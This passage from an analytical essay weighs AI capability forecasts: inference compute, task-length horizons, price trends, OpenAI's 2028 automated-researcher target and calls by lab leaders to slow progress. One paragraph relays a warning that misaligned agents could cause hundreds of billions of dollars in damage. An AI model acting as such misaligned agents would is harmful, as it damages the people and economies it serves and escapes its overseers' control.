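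The steps shrink from 60-fold to 24-fold to sevenfold. Models appear to have reached the third step, since Astra's successful attempts at the Erdős problems took up to 84 hours. Those attempts cost so little per hour that a single line of reasoning will probably become too slow for a laboratory before it becomes too expensive.

A year later, Brown went further, saying in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that recent models, with a reasonable program around them, could work for weeks on some benchmarks before levelling off. He cited AISI's finding that models were still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's longest test supports him only in part, because two of the five models had levelled off by then. Brown added that he hadn't yet left a model to run for weeks on his own projects.

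To disprove the claim, someone would have to run a model for a month and find that it stopped improving after a few days. Brown pointed out that OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, so nobody has much reason to run such a test. METR has the same difficulty with scores at a fixed budget, which summarise a model well only if its performance curve flattens early.

He also described tasks on which extra compute doesn't help. A person or model that doesn't know Abraham Lincoln's date of birth won't recall it after a week of thinking. Sudoku is the opposite case, because trying random numbers eventually works. He thought research judgement was closer to the Lincoln example. Models made the poker algorithms from his doctorate about 1,000 times faster, but they couldn't invent a better algorithm however long he let them work. He expected newer models to improve at this, so the plateau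 he described isn't fixed.

Brown is less convincing on prices. In his 2026 lecture, he suggested that a capability costing $1 million today might cost $100 a year later, a 10,000-fold fall. The fastest average rate Emberson and Roodman found, for newly reached scores, is about 75-fold a year, which would leave the price at about $13,000. The ARC-AGI-1 prices did fall by a factor of thousands, but from an unusually wasteful starting point.

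OpenAI sells inference, and Brown also had a more immediate interest in the argument. He told No Priors that he wrote his essay on evaluation after people doubted GPT-5.5, whose published scores were only a few points higher than GPT-5.4's. Plotting scores against compute made GPT-5.5 look much better, because it needed less reasoning. His proposal is still sound, and AISI independently reached a similar conclusion.

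### Targets for 2027 and 2028

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if the trend in task lengths holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in late December 2026. If it doubles every seven months, the older rate, it will reach 80 hours in July 2027. The forecast therefore allows for a considerable slowdown on tasks like METR's.

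The prediction looks much less reliable for real research. The success rates OpenAI published for its own research tasks imply a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 80 hours in December 2028.

At those rates, the horizon at a 50% success rate would be about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. An agent like that would be very useful, but it would still need people to plan longer projects and catch its failures. To meet an ambitious version of the target, OpenAI would need to progress faster than its recent trend. Because the company also decides what counts as an automated researcher, success rates by task length are a better measure for outsiders to use.

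Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. His remark concerns how useful agents are, and it deserves some weight because he is investing heavily in AI and gains little from sounding disappointed, though it may partly reflect Meta's own position. It is compatible with the trend in 50 percent horizons because OpenAI's implied 80 percent horizon barely moved between March and October, so anyone who needed reliable agents would have noticed little change.

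### Leaders who now want to go slower

By September 2026 the best-known prediction from a laboratory leader was that progress would be too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He hoped that slowing down might add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to 12 months.

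This forecast is about the overall speed of progress and doesn't specify whether the gains come from training, inference or AI's help with research. METR's investigation at Anthropic, published two months later, supports the general claim but puts the start of the faster progress in October 2025, well before the summer Amodei named. His forecast would have been wrong if progress had returned to its earlier rate by the time of METR's investigation.

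Altman said he agreed, and so did Elon Musk. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible share sale. Investors may take a warning that AI is improving dangerously fast as good news about the product. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says the essay could be read as marketing before the share sale but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. A company that accepted binding limits would lose sales, so its support for specific rules is better evidence of sincerity than its warning.

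Amodei has since moved towards such rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes a follow-up essay whose principles for legislation include employee-level access for outside evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, according to Alberto, and the Chinese side called the first essay a "Cold War playbook".

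If companies agree to hold back, forecasts like Ord's prediction of appreciable slowing from 2027 will become harder to check. Scores could flatten because reasoning training could no longer be scaled up cheaply, or because developers had chosen not to scale it further when they still could. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if evaluators inside the companies published training compute and the scores of unreleased models, the kinds of data Anthropic removed from METR's report.
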